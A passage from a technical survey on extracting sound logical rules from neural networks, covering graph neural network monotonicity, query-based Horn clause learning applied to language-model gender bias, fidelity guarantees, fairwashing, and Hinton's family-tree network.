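- niece(X,Y) ← niece(X,Z), (aunt(Y,X) or uncle(Y,X)), brother(Y,Z)

The rule never applies to aunts because the last condition requires Y to be someone's brother, although the middle condition seems to cover both aunts and uncles. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the rule is a compromise between covering every niece and excluding nephews. "Aunt or uncle" fits every niece but also every nephew, and the other two conditions ensure that X is female but exclude aunts. A reader who saw only the relation with the largest weight in each slot would miss this.

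Recent work still uses the approach of adding up evidence. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) presents FLARE, short for "Fuzzy Rules with Additive Evidence". When a model adds up evidence before applying a threshold, a prediction can depend on several rules that would each be too weak alone to produce it.

### Recursive rules that run once

The niece rule has "niece" in its body, and several of MMDRUM's top rules are recursive in the same way. One of them makes X an uncle of Y if X is the brother of an uncle of Y. These rules look like the recursive ancestor clause, but Neural-LP, DRUM and GLIDR check each condition once against the facts they are given, unlike an ILP program.

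Applying the ancestor clauses once to the parent facts alone finds only parents. If one of these models had learned both clauses, a reader who applied them repeatedly until they produced nothing new would wrongly conclude that the model also predicts grandparents and great-grandparents.

You could make the model behave recursively by adding its predictions to the data and running it again. MMDRUM's rules would derive the same facts as the model in every round, because the two agree on every dataset. If the rules read from an ordinary DRUM model derive under 7% of its predictions in the first round, they would start the second without most of the facts the model had added.

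## When a graph neural network can be written as rules

Because DRUM counts paths, some DRUM models have no equivalent Datalog program. A graph neural network (GNN) also adds up evidence from around the graph, and with ordinary weights it can subtract evidence too. GNNs are often used to complete knowledge graphs, and researchers have identified fairly precisely which ones are equivalent to a set of rules.

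### From a graph to a prediction

A GNN keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for every entity in the graph. At the start, each position in the vector records whether one single-term predicate, such as "person", holds of that entity. Each layer then replaces every entity's vector with a new one:

- new vector of v = σ(b + A × old vector of v + Σ_c B_c × agg_c)

Here agg_c combines the old vectors of all the entities that v points to with relation c, for example by adding them up or taking the largest number in each position. A and B_c are weight matrices, b is a vector, and σ is a simple function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, each position, or channel, again stands for a predicate. The network predicts that the predicate holds of v if v's number in that channel reaches a threshold.

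Two layers are enough to find the grandparents in the four-person family. Each person starts with the number 1. The first layer adds up the numbers of each person's children, which gives 1 for Ann, Bob and Cal and 0 for Dee. The second layer does the same with the new numbers, which gives 1 for Ann and Bob and 0 for Cal and Dee. With a threshold of 1, the network predicts is_grandparent(ann) and is_grandparent(bob).

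This network labels people, but it can't add arrows between them, such as ancestor(ann,cal). One way around this is to give pairs of people their own nodes. In a common version, the network can make predictions only about pairs that appear together in an input fact. Given only the parent facts, it could never predict that Ann is Cal's ancestor.

### What negative weights do

Datalog programs are monotonic, meaning that adding facts never removes a conclusion, so a network that sometimes loses a prediction when facts are added to the graph can't be equivalent to one. Suppose a one-layer network computes 1 minus the number of a person's children, and predicts childless(X) if the result is at least 1. If Dee has no children in the graph, the network predicts childless(dee). Adding parent(dee,eve) lowers her score to 0 and removes the prediction. Any Horn clause that derived childless(dee) before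 would still derive it, so no clause for "childless" is sound for this network, even though the network correctly identifies people without children.

If all the weights in A and B_c are zero or more, and σ never falls as its input rises, a network that uses sums or maximums is monotonic, because adding a fact never lowers its numbers. A network with negative weights can also be monotonic, for instance if two of them cancel out. But *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Wałęga and Cuenca Grau, 2026) proves that every monotonic network has an equivalent one without negative weights, so banning negative weights doesn't rule out any monotonic behaviour. The proof covers networks that label nodes, on graphs with one kind of edge.

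A monotonic network can express "at least three neighbours are ill" or "someone within three steps is ill". It can't express "exactly three neighbours are ill" or "an even number of neighbours are ill", because one more ill neighbour could make either statement false.

### Networks with equivalent rules

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog*, proved that networks with non-negative weights and max or sum aggregation are equivalent to Datalog programs, given some mild conditions on σ that ReLU meets. The grandparent network is equivalent to a single rule:

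- is_grandparent(X) ← parent(X,Y), parent(Y,Z)

If you raise its threshold to 2, it requires two grandchildren, and the program needs inequalities:

- is_grandparent(X) ← parent(X,Y), parent(Y,Z₁), parent(Y,Z₂), Z₁ ≠ Z₂
- is_grandparent(X) ← parent(X,Y₁), parent(Y₁,Z₁), parent(X,Y₂), parent(Y₂,Z₂), Y₁ ≠ Y₂

The first rule covers two grandchildren through one child, and the second covers grandchildren through different children. The rules for networks that use only maximums never need inequalities, since a second neighbour with the same vector doesn't change a maximum. Wałęga and Cuenca Grau (2026), in *Preservation Theorems for Unravelling-Invariant Classes*, make the same distinction in another logic, where sums correspond to "at least k neighbours" and maximums only to "at least one".

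A person can have any number of neighbours, but as with DRUM, the rules only need to count up to a certain number. Tena Cucala and colleagues show that a computer could calculate this number for each layer and then find the whole program. Because the set of candidate rules is enormous, they present this as a starting point for practical methods.

Equivalence here means that one run of the network matches one round of the rules. A network with two layers can't use facts more than two steps away, so no fixed network of this kind computes "ancestor" in full, only ancestors up to a set number of generations back. *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) gives a similarly limited guarantee for a different kind of network. A system called Neural NP4G learned a circuit that determines whether one point in a graph can reach another within six edges, which would cover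 six generations in a family tree. It did this by combining circuits it had already learned for two and four edges. The researchers expanded the circuit into a formula and proved it correct, assuming exact arithmetic, for every finite graph of the kind they specified.

### Testing one rule

You can check whether one rule is sound for a monotonic network without having the whole equivalent program. You turn the body of the rule into a small dataset and run the network on it. For the grandparent rule, the dataset is parent(a,b) and parent(b,c), and the rule is sound if the network predicts is_grandparent(a).

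You then repeat this for every way the variables could stand for the same person. One case is parent(a,a), where someone is their own parent, because "every possible dataset" includes families that are impossible in real life. Three variables give five cases. If the network passes all five, the rule is sound, because any dataset to which the rule applies contains a copy of one of them, and the other facts can't lower the score.

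If the network fails a case, the small dataset for that case is a counterexample to the rule. For example, with the threshold at 2, the grandparent rule fails on parent(a,b) and parent(b,c) because a has only one grandchild. The cases where two variables stand for the same person matter when a network sums over neighbours. Without its inequality, the first of the two-grandchildren rules passes when Z₁ and Z₂ are different people but fails when they are the same.

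### Accurate networks with no sound rules

The relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN) is a common baseline for completing knowledge graphs. It adds up its neighbours' vectors, and its weights can be positive or negative. For *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, the researchers examined the weights behind each output channel to see whether it could have sound rules anyway. The main types of channel are:

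- Safe: only non-negative weights contribute to the channel, in any layer.
- Increasing: a new fact can't lower the number, though some of the weights may be negative.
- Unbounded: some set of new facts can push the number below any threshold.

The test on small datasets works for safe and increasing channels, and for stable ones, whose numbers never change when the graph grows. Unbounded channels have no sound rules, and the proof shows how to build a counterexample to any rule you propose.

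For a two-layer network, you start with the small dataset from the rule's body, in which the rule derives its conclusion about some entity a. You link a new node b to a, and d more new nodes to b, choosing the relations and the labels of the d nodes so that their combined effect on a is negative. Once d is large enough, each further node lowers a's number by the same amount. If a starts 1 above the threshold and each new node subtracts 0.02, 51 new nodes cancel the prediction. The rule still derives its conclusion because its body is still in the dataset, but the network no longer predicts that conclusion, so the rule is unsound.

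The researchers trained R-GCNs on datasets for which they knew some correct rules. A framework called LogInfer makes these datasets by choosing rules of a simple form, such as S(X,Y) ← R(X,Y) or the symmetry rule R(Y,X) ← R(X,Y), and adding the facts that follow from them to an existing knowledge graph. In two of the datasets, the researchers added far more of these facts than usual to make the rules as easy as possible to learn.

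Every output channel of every unrestricted R-GCN was unbounded, so no Datalog rule was sound for any of them. Their accuracy on the six datasets made from monotonic rules was between 92.2% and 99.7%. The researchers also trained a version called MGCN, resetting its negative weights to zero after every training step. Its accuracy was between 97.5% and 100%. At least 98% of the known rules were sound for MGCN on the three datasets based on WordNet, and between 52% and 91% were sound on the three based on Freebase.

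A channel becomes unbounded if even one combination of labels and relations has a negative effect, however small, and nothing in ordinary training discourages this. The R-GCN result is therefore less surprising than the researchers suggest. It proves that these networks hadn't learned to follow any rule without exception, though they may still have followed the known rules on almost every graph anyone would give them.

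The proof also assumes that the network adds up the values from a node's neighbours without dividing by their number, which the original R-GCN design allows. With division, 51 identical neighbours would have the same effect as one.

### Accuracy against sound rules

A network in which only some channels are monotonic falls between an ordinary R-GCN and an MGCN. The researchers produced such networks by setting the smallest weights to zero after each pass through the training data, until more than a chosen share of the output channels were stable or increasing. The table shows the results on a WordNet dataset that mixes monotonic rules with rules that have exceptions, of the form T(X,Y) ← R(X,Y), not S(Y,Z).

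| Monotonic channels required | Accuracy | Known monotonic rules that were sound | Sound rules with one condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement (R-GCN) | 89.0% | 0% | 0 |
| More than 0% | 79.5% | 0% | 5 |
| More than 25% | 71.1% | 8% | 10 |
| More than 50% | 69.6% | 30% | 36 |
| All (MGCN) | 66.9% | 52% | 31 |

The researchers designed this test to be hard for monotonic networks, which can at best learn the rules without their exceptions. They chose false facts that a network would predict if it had missed those exceptions.

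The trade-off largely disappeared on ordinary benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 60.4% for the R-GCN to 91.9% for the MGCN on a NELL benchmark, and from 94.0% to 95.2% on a WordNet benchmark. Much of the NELL gain may come from the choice of threshold, because the researchers had few usable examples for setting it. The R-GCN scored slightly higher on both benchmarks on a measure that doesn't depend on the threshold.

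The MGCNs also had thousands of sound rules with two conditions, but most of these are probably one-condition rules with an unnecessary condition added. Adding a condition to a sound rule always gives another sound rule, and each of the WordNet datasets made with LogInfer had about 98 sound rules with two conditions for every one with a single condition.

### Scoring pairs of entities

In 2025, Morris and colleagues extended these results to GNNs with scoring functions, which can predict a link between any two entities. The GNN computes a vector for each entity as before. The scoring function takes a relation and two entities' vectors and returns a score, and the model predicts the link if the score is high enough. One scoring function, RESCAL, multiplies each entry of the first vector by each entry of the second and by a weight for that combination, then adds up the results. If the weights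 are non-negative, larger vectors can't lower the score, so the whole model is monotonic and the test on small datasets still works.

Another popular scoring function, TransE, measures the distance between two vectors after shifting one of them. Raising an entry can increase the distance, whatever the weights are. Morris and colleagues prove that monotonic models have equivalent Datalog programs if the GNN uses maximums, or if it uses sums and the scoring function has the same form as RESCAL.

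A monotonic model of this kind can't learn "grandparent" correctly from parent facts. Suppose everyone starts with the same label, and the model correctly predicts that in a line of three people, the oldest is the youngest's grandparent. In the four-person family, Ann also has a child and a grandchild, and the additional facts can't lower any number in her vector, so her vector is at least as large as that of the oldest person in the line of three. Dee's vector is at least as large as the youngest person's for the same reason. The score depends only on the two vectors, so the model must predict that Ann is Dee's grandparent, but she is Dee's great-grandparent.

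Morris and colleagues state the general problem for GNNs that use maximums. A rule that connects X to Y through a shared Z can be sound only if a broader rule without the shared Z is sound too. For grandparents, their example would become:

- grandparent(X,Y) ← parent(X,Z₁), parent(Z₂,Y)

With "ancestor" in the head, this is the clause Popper rejected as too general, because it covers anyone with a child and anyone with a parent.

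Restricting the models to be monotonic reduced accuracy only slightly in most of the experiments. With RESCAL and maximums, accuracy on the symmetry dataset fell from 96.1% to 94.3%, and 92% of the known rules were sound. But a model can also have many sound rules because it predicts that almost everything is true. With a scoring function called NAM, 970 of the 980 possible one-condition rules were sound on the NELL benchmark. That model predicted every true fact in the test, but only 52% of its positive predictions were correct.

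### Averages

Many GNNs average the vectors of each node's neighbours, which isn't monotonic even when all the weights are non-negative. If Alice has met one person with flu, meeting a healthy person lowers the average. Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, describe a network that gives a node a label exactly when at least half its neighbours have that label. No formula of first-order logic can express this, so no Datalog program can either.

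Some rules can still be sound for these networks, but very few kinds. Suppose it is sound to say that Alice has flu if she has met someone with flu. The network must then diagnose her even if only one of her million contacts is ill. By that point the average is practically the same as if nobody were ill, so the network must diagnose anyone who has met anyone. (This assumes that a score exactly at the threshold counts as a prediction. Morris and Horrocks note that a strict threshold leads to different results.)

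The limits are just as severe for links. When the network has a node for each pair, a symmetry rule can be sound only if the network predicts the relation for every pair it considers. Morris and Horrocks trained averaging networks with non-negative weights on the dataset made from symmetry rules. The networks reached 100% accuracy but had an average of 0.4 sound rules each. All the symmetry rules were sound for the MGCN, which uses sums instead of averages.

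Morris and Horrocks can nevertheless give a sound rule for any single prediction, by allowing rules to set upper limits on counts. If the network diagnoses flu in Alice, who has two contacts, one of them ill, the rule might be that people have flu if they have exactly two contacts and at least one is ill. This is not a Horn clause, because "exactly two" rules out a third contact. The rule includes everything about Alice's surroundings that could have affected the prediction, so it can get long. On LUBM, a benchmark about universities, such rules had 25 conditions on average.

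Simpler monotonic rules were enough for all but 22 of 1,990 correct predictions on LUBM, but some of these rules were absurd, such as the rule that everything is a publication. The averaging networks with non-negative weights had an average accuracy of 91.5% on this benchmark, so you might not have suspected a problem from the test results.

### Is "every possible dataset" too strict?

A genealogist could reasonably object to the R-GCN result because a counterexample to a rule might require someone to have 51 parents. For family records, a rule is good enough if it holds for every family that could exist. The R-GCN paper lists weaker definitions of soundness as future work.

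One option is to prove the rule only for a limited set of graphs. In the earlier example, where a's score starts 1 above the threshold and each new node subtracts 0.02, the rule holds with up to 50 such nodes if nothing else lowers the score. A proof for all families with at most two parents per person and 20 children would be just as useful to the genealogist as a proof for every dataset. It would also be harder to obtain, because running the rule's body alone doesn't prove the rule for a network that isn't monotonic. You would have to find the surroundings that lower the score most within those limits.

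Limiting how many neighbours each node can have also affects which logic can describe a network. *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout* (Funk and Kojelis, 2026) studies GNNs that can also combine information from the whole graph. With a limit on neighbours, these networks can express exactly the first-order properties that a known logic for counting neighbours and nodes can express. Without the limit, they can also express properties outside that logic. The logic includes negation, so even on realistic graphs, describing many networks would take more than Horn clauses.

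A guarantee for one fixed dataset is much easier to get. You run the network and the rules on the dataset and compare the results. But agreement on one dataset can be a coincidence. In the four-person family, the "childless" network picks out only Dee, and so does this rule:

- childless(X) ← parent(W,Z), parent(Z,Y), parent(Y,X)

According to the rule, anyone with a great-grandparent is childless. It matches the network perfectly on this family but fails as soon as Dee has a child. People use these networks because their knowledge graphs are incomplete, so they should expect to add facts.

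In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) find, for each node, a smallest set of features enough to preserve the network's classification. They then train decision trees on these sets and read general rules off the trees. The rules are compact and have high fidelity on benchmarks, but have no guarantee for other graphs.

For most purposes, a better compromise is to require soundness on every dataset but completeness on only one. The rules that Morris and Horrocks build for single predictions work this way, as does the faster of Wang and colleagues' algorithms for DRUM. On a new graph, the rules may miss some of the network's predictions, but they won't derive anything the network doesn't predict.

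The strict definition is also worth keeping for graphs that strangers can edit, because someone could add the 51 nodes on purpose.

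## Extracting rules from a network by questioning it

The proofs that certain rules are sound for a graph neural network depend on its weights and work best when none of the weights are negative. Ordinary language models have negative weights, and companies often keep the weights private. But anyone who can use a model can ask it questions and look for rules that fit the answers.

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers on extracting rules from trained networks. Pedagogical methods, such as Craven and Shavlik's Trepan, use only the network's inputs and outputs. Decompositional methods find rules for each unit inside the network and then combine them. Eclectic methods also use information about the units, but their rules relate inputs directly to outputs.

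In *NEUROLOGIC*, Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) extract rules from the activations of a network that labels tweets with one of four emotions. For each emotion, they find the 15 units in a layer that best separate tweets with that emotion from the rest, then build rules from whether each unit is above a threshold. Rules based on the last layer labelled 80.58% of tweets correctly, compared with 80.59% for the network. These similar accuracies don't show how often the rules and the network agree. If the two made their mistakes on different tweets, they would disagree on almost 39% of all tweets. Geng and colleagues measured agreement directly on four smaller benchmarks, where it was between 90% and 93%.

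### Learning Horn clauses from yes-or-no answers

In 1992, Dana Angluin, Michael Frazier and Leonard Pitt published an algorithm that learns Horn clauses by asking questions. The clauses are propositional, so they are built from whole statements that are either true or false, with no variables like X and Y. Some of them, unlike those in the earlier examples, have no conclusion. These clauses rule out a combination of statements and can be written with "impossible" as the conclusion.

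Suppose a network reads a description of a person and accepts or rejects it. A description can include any of four statements: the person has a child, has a grandchild, is childless, or is left-handed. The network rejects a description only if it breaks one of these clauses:

- child ← grandchild
- impossible ← child, childless

The learner has to discover these clauses using two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular description. An equivalence query checks whether the learner's current clauses accept exactly the same descriptions as the network. If they don't, the learner gets a counterexample, a description that either the clauses or the network accepts but the other rejects.

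1. The learner starts with no clauses, so it accepts everything. The first counterexample is {grandchild, childless}, which the network rejects. The learner can't tell what is wrong with it, so it adds every clause that has these two statements as its body and rejects the description. The possible conclusions are "child", "left-handed" and "impossible".
2. The next counterexample is {grandchild, left-handed}, which the network also rejects. The two descriptions have only "grandchild" in common, so the learner asks about {grandchild} alone. The network rejects that too. The learner replaces the first description with this shorter one, and now has four clauses with "grandchild" as the body. Their conclusions are "child", "childless", "left-handed" and "impossible".
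3. The network accepts the next counterexample, {child, grandchild}. This description breaks every clause except child ← grandchild, so the learner deletes the other three.
4. The network rejects {child, childless}. This has nothing in common with {grandchild}, so the learner asks about a description with no statements at all. The network accepts it, which means that the two rejected descriptions may well have different faults. The learner keeps both and rebuilds the clauses for each.
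5. {child, grandchild} comes up again and removes the same three wrong clauses. The remaining clauses are equivalent to the network's two, and the next equivalence query confirms this.

The learner needed six equivalence queries and two membership queries. This saves little when there are only 16 possible descriptions. But each extra statement doubles the number of descriptions, while the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of statements and clauses.

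The second step works because the overlap of two descriptions obeys any Horn clause that both obey, which is not true of clauses in general. If the overlap contains the whole body of the clause, so do both descriptions. Both must then contain the conclusion, so the overlap does too.

### When no set of Horn clauses fits

A slightly different network breaks this property. Suppose it also rejects any description that includes neither "child" nor "childless", since everyone is one or the other. It then accepts {child} and {childless} but rejects their overlap, which is empty, and no set of Horn clauses can do that.

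The 1992 algorithm may never finish with this network. When the learner receives the empty description as a counterexample, it adds clauses with no conditions, such as "everyone has a child" and "everyone is childless". The descriptions {child} and {childless} then cause it to remove all of these clauses, which returns it to its starting state.

Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) think a neural network is very unlikely to match a set of Horn clauses exactly, so their version of the algorithm, in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, stores the descriptions that the network accepted. If a rejected description is exactly the overlap of some accepted ones, no Horn clause can exclude it without also excluding one of those. The algorithm puts such a description on a separate list of exceptions and continues.

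The algorithm returns the Horn envelope, a smallest set of clauses that implies every Horn clause all accepted descriptions obey. For the second network, it returns the same two clauses as for the first. Eight of the 16 descriptions satisfy both clauses, but the second network accepts only six.

An envelope can also be almost useless. If a network accepted a description only when it contained an odd number of the four statements, the envelope would have a single clause, which would rule out descriptions containing all four. This clause would be true of everything the network accepts, but it would also allow seven descriptions that the network rejects.

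Blum and colleagues prove that their algorithm always finishes if it can make true equivalence queries. It may take exponential time, but takes polynomial time when there are few exceptions.

### Asking language models about nurses and footballers

A language model can answer membership queries, but it can't check a set of clauses against every prediction it would make. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that finitely many membership answers are generally not enough to identify the target. Blum and colleagues replace each equivalence query with a batch of random descriptions. If the clauses and the model disagree about a description, that description becomes the counterexample. If they agree on the whole batch, the learner stops.

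The researchers tested four older language models that fill in missing words: BERT-base, BERT-large, RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large. Each description gave a person's birth period, region, occupation and gender. A program turned everything except the gender into a sentence with a blank for the pronoun, such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer". The description counted as accepted if the model gave a higher probability to the pronoun that matched the gender. For a male nurse born in Europe between 1892 and 1934, one model gave "she" a probability of 79% and "he" 7%, so the description counted as rejected.

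Blum and colleagues ran the algorithm ten times on each model, with a limit of 200 simulated equivalence queries. Five rules came out in every run on every model:

- impossible ← nurse, male
- impossible ← priest, female
- impossible ← mathematician, female
- impossible ← footballer, female
- impossible ← banker, female

For the two smaller models, "nurse" was the only occupation that ruled out men regardless of time and place. The larger models also ruled out male dancers. More peculiarly, the rules from all ten runs on BERT-large allowed female lawyers only in Australia.

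A rule like "impossible ← footballer, female" means that the models give "he" a higher probability than "she" for a footballer when nothing else indicates the person's gender. It doesn't mean that the models treat female footballers as impossible, and a split of 51% to 49% would produce the same rule as one of 99% to 1%. The researchers had picked ten occupations that showed clear gender bias in an earlier test of the same models, so the rules mostly confirm a bias they already knew about, though the rules could have shown that it depended on time or place.

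The limit on queries also affects the results. With a limit of 100, seven of the ten runs on RoBERTa-large produced a rule that allowed male singers only before 1875. With a limit of 200, fewer than seven runs produced this rule. When the model rejects a description, the algorithm adds every clause that could explain the rejection. It deletes the wrong ones only as later counterexamples arrive, so a run that stops early may keep clauses that don't match the model's behavior.

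Sampling wasn't really necessary in this experiment. Counting "unknown", there are six periods, ten places and 11 occupations, which makes only 660 different sentences. Someone could have put all of them to a model, probably within minutes, and checked the clauses against every answer. Blum and colleagues' runs with 200 queries took 12 to 16 hours each. The method would be more useful with a vocabulary too large to test exhaustively.

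### Newer models and inconsistent answers

Researchers have adapted the same approach to other kinds of description. Ozaki's *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples* discusses work on automata and ontologies as well as Horn clauses. An ontology defines the concepts in a subject and states how they relate, for example that every conifer bears cones.

In *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*, Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues (2025) extracted ontologies from four chat models (Mistral, Mixtral, Llama 2 and Llama 3). The ontologies are expressed in EL, a logic limited enough to count as a form of Horn logic. A typical question is "Can Algae be considered a subcategory of Plant?"

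Language models sometimes give contradictory answers. A model might answer "true" to "every grandmother is a grandparent" and "every grandparent is a parent", but "false" to "every grandmother is a parent". Magnini and colleagues count anything that follows from a model's "true" answers as true, even if the model answers "false", and they keep only the first answer to each question. The resulting ontology is consistent but can contain statements that the model classifies as false, and a reader wouldn't see the contradiction.

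The researchers compared the results with ontologies that people had written. On one about family generations, the average F1 score across all models and ways of asking was 0.48. The best score on an ontology about animals was 0.78. Questions in plain English had an average score of 0.51, compared with 0.26 for the same questions in a formal notation. Some models tended to answer "true" to any long question, so Magnini and colleagues split or shortened long questions where they could.

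When a program that knew the correct ontology answered the questions instead, the scores were between 0.89 and 1, so the learning algorithm was not the main problem. A low score could mean that the model didn't know the subject, that it knew the subject but answered badly, or that the human-written ontology left something out. For example, one learned statement was that carnivores eat some animal, which is correct but doesn't follow from the ontology used for scoring.

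### Rules about a network or rules about the world

These scores don't show how well the extracted ontology matches the model's own answers. Whether that matters depends on what you want the rules for. In *Rule Extraction* (2004), Zhi-Hua Zhou distinguished extracting rules *for* neural networks, to explain what a network does, from extracting rules *using* neural networks, to get accurate rules about the world.

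The two aims can conflict. If a network makes a mistake, a rule set that explains the network should repeat it, while a rule set about the world should avoid it. The DNA tree that Craven and Shavlik extracted was right slightly more often than it agreed with its network. That helps someone who wants to recognise promoters, but it makes the tree a worse description of the network. Magnini and colleagues' scores suit someone who wants a good ontology. Fidelity is the relevant measure for Blum and colleagues, who were looking for bias in the models.

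### What agreement on a sample leaves open

Random samples can give a statistical guarantee of fidelity. If a set of rules disagrees with a model on 5% of inputs, the chance that 100 random inputs include no disagreements is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Agreement on all 100 is therefore strong evidence that disagreements are rare, but not that there are none. If the rules were wrong about just one of the 660 sentences, a random sample of 100 would miss it about 86% of the time.

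You need a larger sample if you choose the rules after seeing the answers, because some bad rules may fit them by luck. Magnini and colleagues use a standard formula for the number of inputs:

- ln(|H|/δ)/ε

|H| is the number of rule sets you could have chosen, ε is the largest share of disagreements you would tolerate, and δ is the risk you accept that the true share exceeds ε. With a million possible rule sets, a tolerance of 5% and a risk of 1%, you need 369 inputs, and the rules must fit all of them. This is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

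Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, point out that Blum and colleagues' results have no such guarantee because the number of queries was limited. Ozaki and colleagues repeated the occupation test with decision trees, allowing for some errors on the sample. "Nurse" was again the occupation most strongly linked to women. Their guarantee is fairly loose, since it allows a tree to disagree with the model on up to 20% of sentences. It also required samples of 124 to 546 sentences, although their template could produce only 360 different ones. In six of their 16 settings, testing every possible sentence would have taken fewer queries and shown exactly how the model classifies them.

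Rules can also have high overall fidelity and still fail badly on one subject. Sixty of Blum and colleagues' 660 possible sentences are about nurses. A set of rules that got all of these wrong and everything else right would still have a fidelity of 91%.

The guarantee also covers only inputs drawn the same way as the sample. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, show what can happen with other inputs. They trained small transformers to predict the right closing bracket in sequences of nested brackets, such as "([])". The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

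In the trained model's second layer, attention compares lists of numbers to select an earlier bracket. Friedman and colleagues then simplified the model by cutting these lists from 32 numbers to as few as four. On familiar patterns of brackets, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model's predictions often differed, so someone who had studied only the simplified model would have underestimated the original.

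Another simplification had the opposite effect. The original model spreads its attention over several brackets, and the researchers made it attend only to the one with the highest score. This is close to a simple rule of closing the most recent bracket that is still open. The simplified model closely matched the original on new patterns, but it did slightly better on sequences nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. Someone judging the original by the simplified version would have overestimated how reliable it was on these deeper sequences.

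These simplified models aren't sets of Horn clauses, and unlike a surrogate, they still contain most of the original network. A surrogate could diverge from the network even more, because it may share nothing with it except its answers on the sample. Testing the surrogate on inputs chosen to be unlike the sample would help, but the results with brackets show that passing one such test doesn't guarantee passing another.

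### Rules chosen to mislead

The mismatches so far have been accidental, but they can also be deliberate. Many different sets of rules can have high fidelity to the same model, and whoever publishes the rules can choose among them.

*Fairwashing* means using an explanation to make an unfair model look fair. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a bank that favors one demographic group for no good reason. The bank could tell a rejected applicant, "You would have received the loan if you belonged to a different group," or "You would have received the loan if your income were twice as high." Both statements might be true, but only the first would help the applicant challenge the decision.

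*Fairwashing* (2019) introduced LaundryML, an algorithm that searches many possible rule lists for ones that match the model closely and also score well on a measure of fairness. Experiments on real datasets showed that this is feasible.

A surrogate can agree with a model on most cases and still hide a gap in how it treats two groups. Suppose a bank has 500 applicants from each group, and its model approves 300 (60%) from the first and 200 (40%) from the second. A surrogate could reject 50 people from the first group whom the model approves, and approve 50 from the second whom the model rejects. It would then approve 250 from each group and look fair, while agreeing with the model on 900 of the 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 90%. Measuring fidelity separately for each group wouldn't reveal the problem, because it is 90% in both. You would have to check the direction of the errors, which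 all make the model look harsher on the first group and kinder to the second than it is.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) studied whether misleading explanations can increase people's trust in a model. Their model used race and gender to make bail decisions. People with legal training were more likely to trust it if they saw an explanation that matched its decisions well but did not mention race or gender.

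Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* that misleading rules can keep working on people who weren't in the original sample, and can even transfer to other models. They conclude that such rules will be difficult to detect in practice, and propose measuring how much the apparent unfairness varies among all high-fidelity explanations. In the bank example, surrogates with 90% fidelity could show any gap between the groups from zero to 40 percentage points, if the rules were flexible enough. A published surrogate with no gap would then be very weak evidence of fairness.

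This measurement can show that a surrogate is too loose to settle the question, but it can't prove that anyone chose it dishonestly. An auditor could check more directly by questioning the model itself, either comparing the approval rates of the two groups or changing only an applicant's group to see whether the decision changes. The second test would miss a model that relied on something closely linked to the group, such as a postcode, but the first would still show the gap. Both tests require the bank to let the auditor question the model it actually uses.

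## Rules compared with probes and features on the same family data

Querying a bank's model shows an auditor its decisions, but not how it represents an applicant. Researchers can study that representation with probes, or by looking for features, which are directions in the activations that seem to stand for something. The results are hard to compare with learned rules because the two kinds of research rarely use the same data. One exception is a small dataset about two families, which a neural network learned in 1986 and a rule learner learned in 1990.

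### Two families and six units

*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) uses two made-up families of twelve people, one English and one Italian, with the same structure. In the English family, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria and James have two children, Colin and Charlotte. Arthur's wife is Margaret, and Jennifer's husband is Charles.

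Each question consists of a person and one of twelve relations, such as "father" or "niece". The answer is everyone who has that relation to the person, so the answer to "Colin, aunt" is Margaret and Jennifer. Across the two families, 104 questions have an answer.

The network has one input unit for each of the 24 people and each of the 12 relations, and each question turns on one person unit and one relation unit. These inputs don't show that Colin has more in common with Charlotte than with anyone in Italy. The person units feed into a layer of only six units, and the relation units feed into a separate layer of six. Both layers feed into a central layer of twelve units, which is followed by a layer of six and then an output layer with one unit for each person.

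Hinton trained the network on 100 of the questions for 1,500 passes. After each pass he shrank every weight by 0.2%, so that only the useful ones stayed large. He could then see from the weights leading into the six person units which people switched each one on.

One unit separated the English from the Italians. A second encoded the generation, with medium activity for the middle one, and a third encoded the branch of the family. The training data did not label generations or branches. Most of the other units did not encode nationality, so Arthur's activations were very similar to those of Emilio, his Italian counterpart.

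None of the six units encoded a person's sex. Hinton thinks this is because the relation already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the sex of the person in the question doesn't help the network predict the answer. One of the relation units served only to predict the sex of the answer.

Hinton then tested the network on the four remaining questions. An answer counted as correct only if the right output was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. The network got all four right in one run and three in another, which started from different random weights.

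### One condition at a time

Quinlan (1990), in *Learning Logical Definitions from Relations*, introduced FOIL and tried it on the same families. FOIL starts each clause with its head and adds the most useful condition at each step until the clause covers no negative examples. It then sets aside the positive examples that the clause covers and starts another clause for the rest. Conditions can be negated, so FOIL isn't limited to Horn clauses.

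To decide which condition is most useful, FOIL measures how surprising it is to find a positive example among the cases the clause still covers:

- I = −log₂(positive cases / all cases)

I is 2 bits if a quarter of the cases are positive and 0 if all of them are. A condition's gain is the number of positive cases it keeps multiplied by the fall in I.

Quinlan's worked example is about which points in a small network can be reached from which others. If you read each link as "parent", this is the ancestor problem. FOIL's first clause covers the parents. For the next clause, suppose it has already added parent(X,Z). There are now 18 positive cases and 54 negative ones, so I is 2. The remaining choice is between these two conditions:

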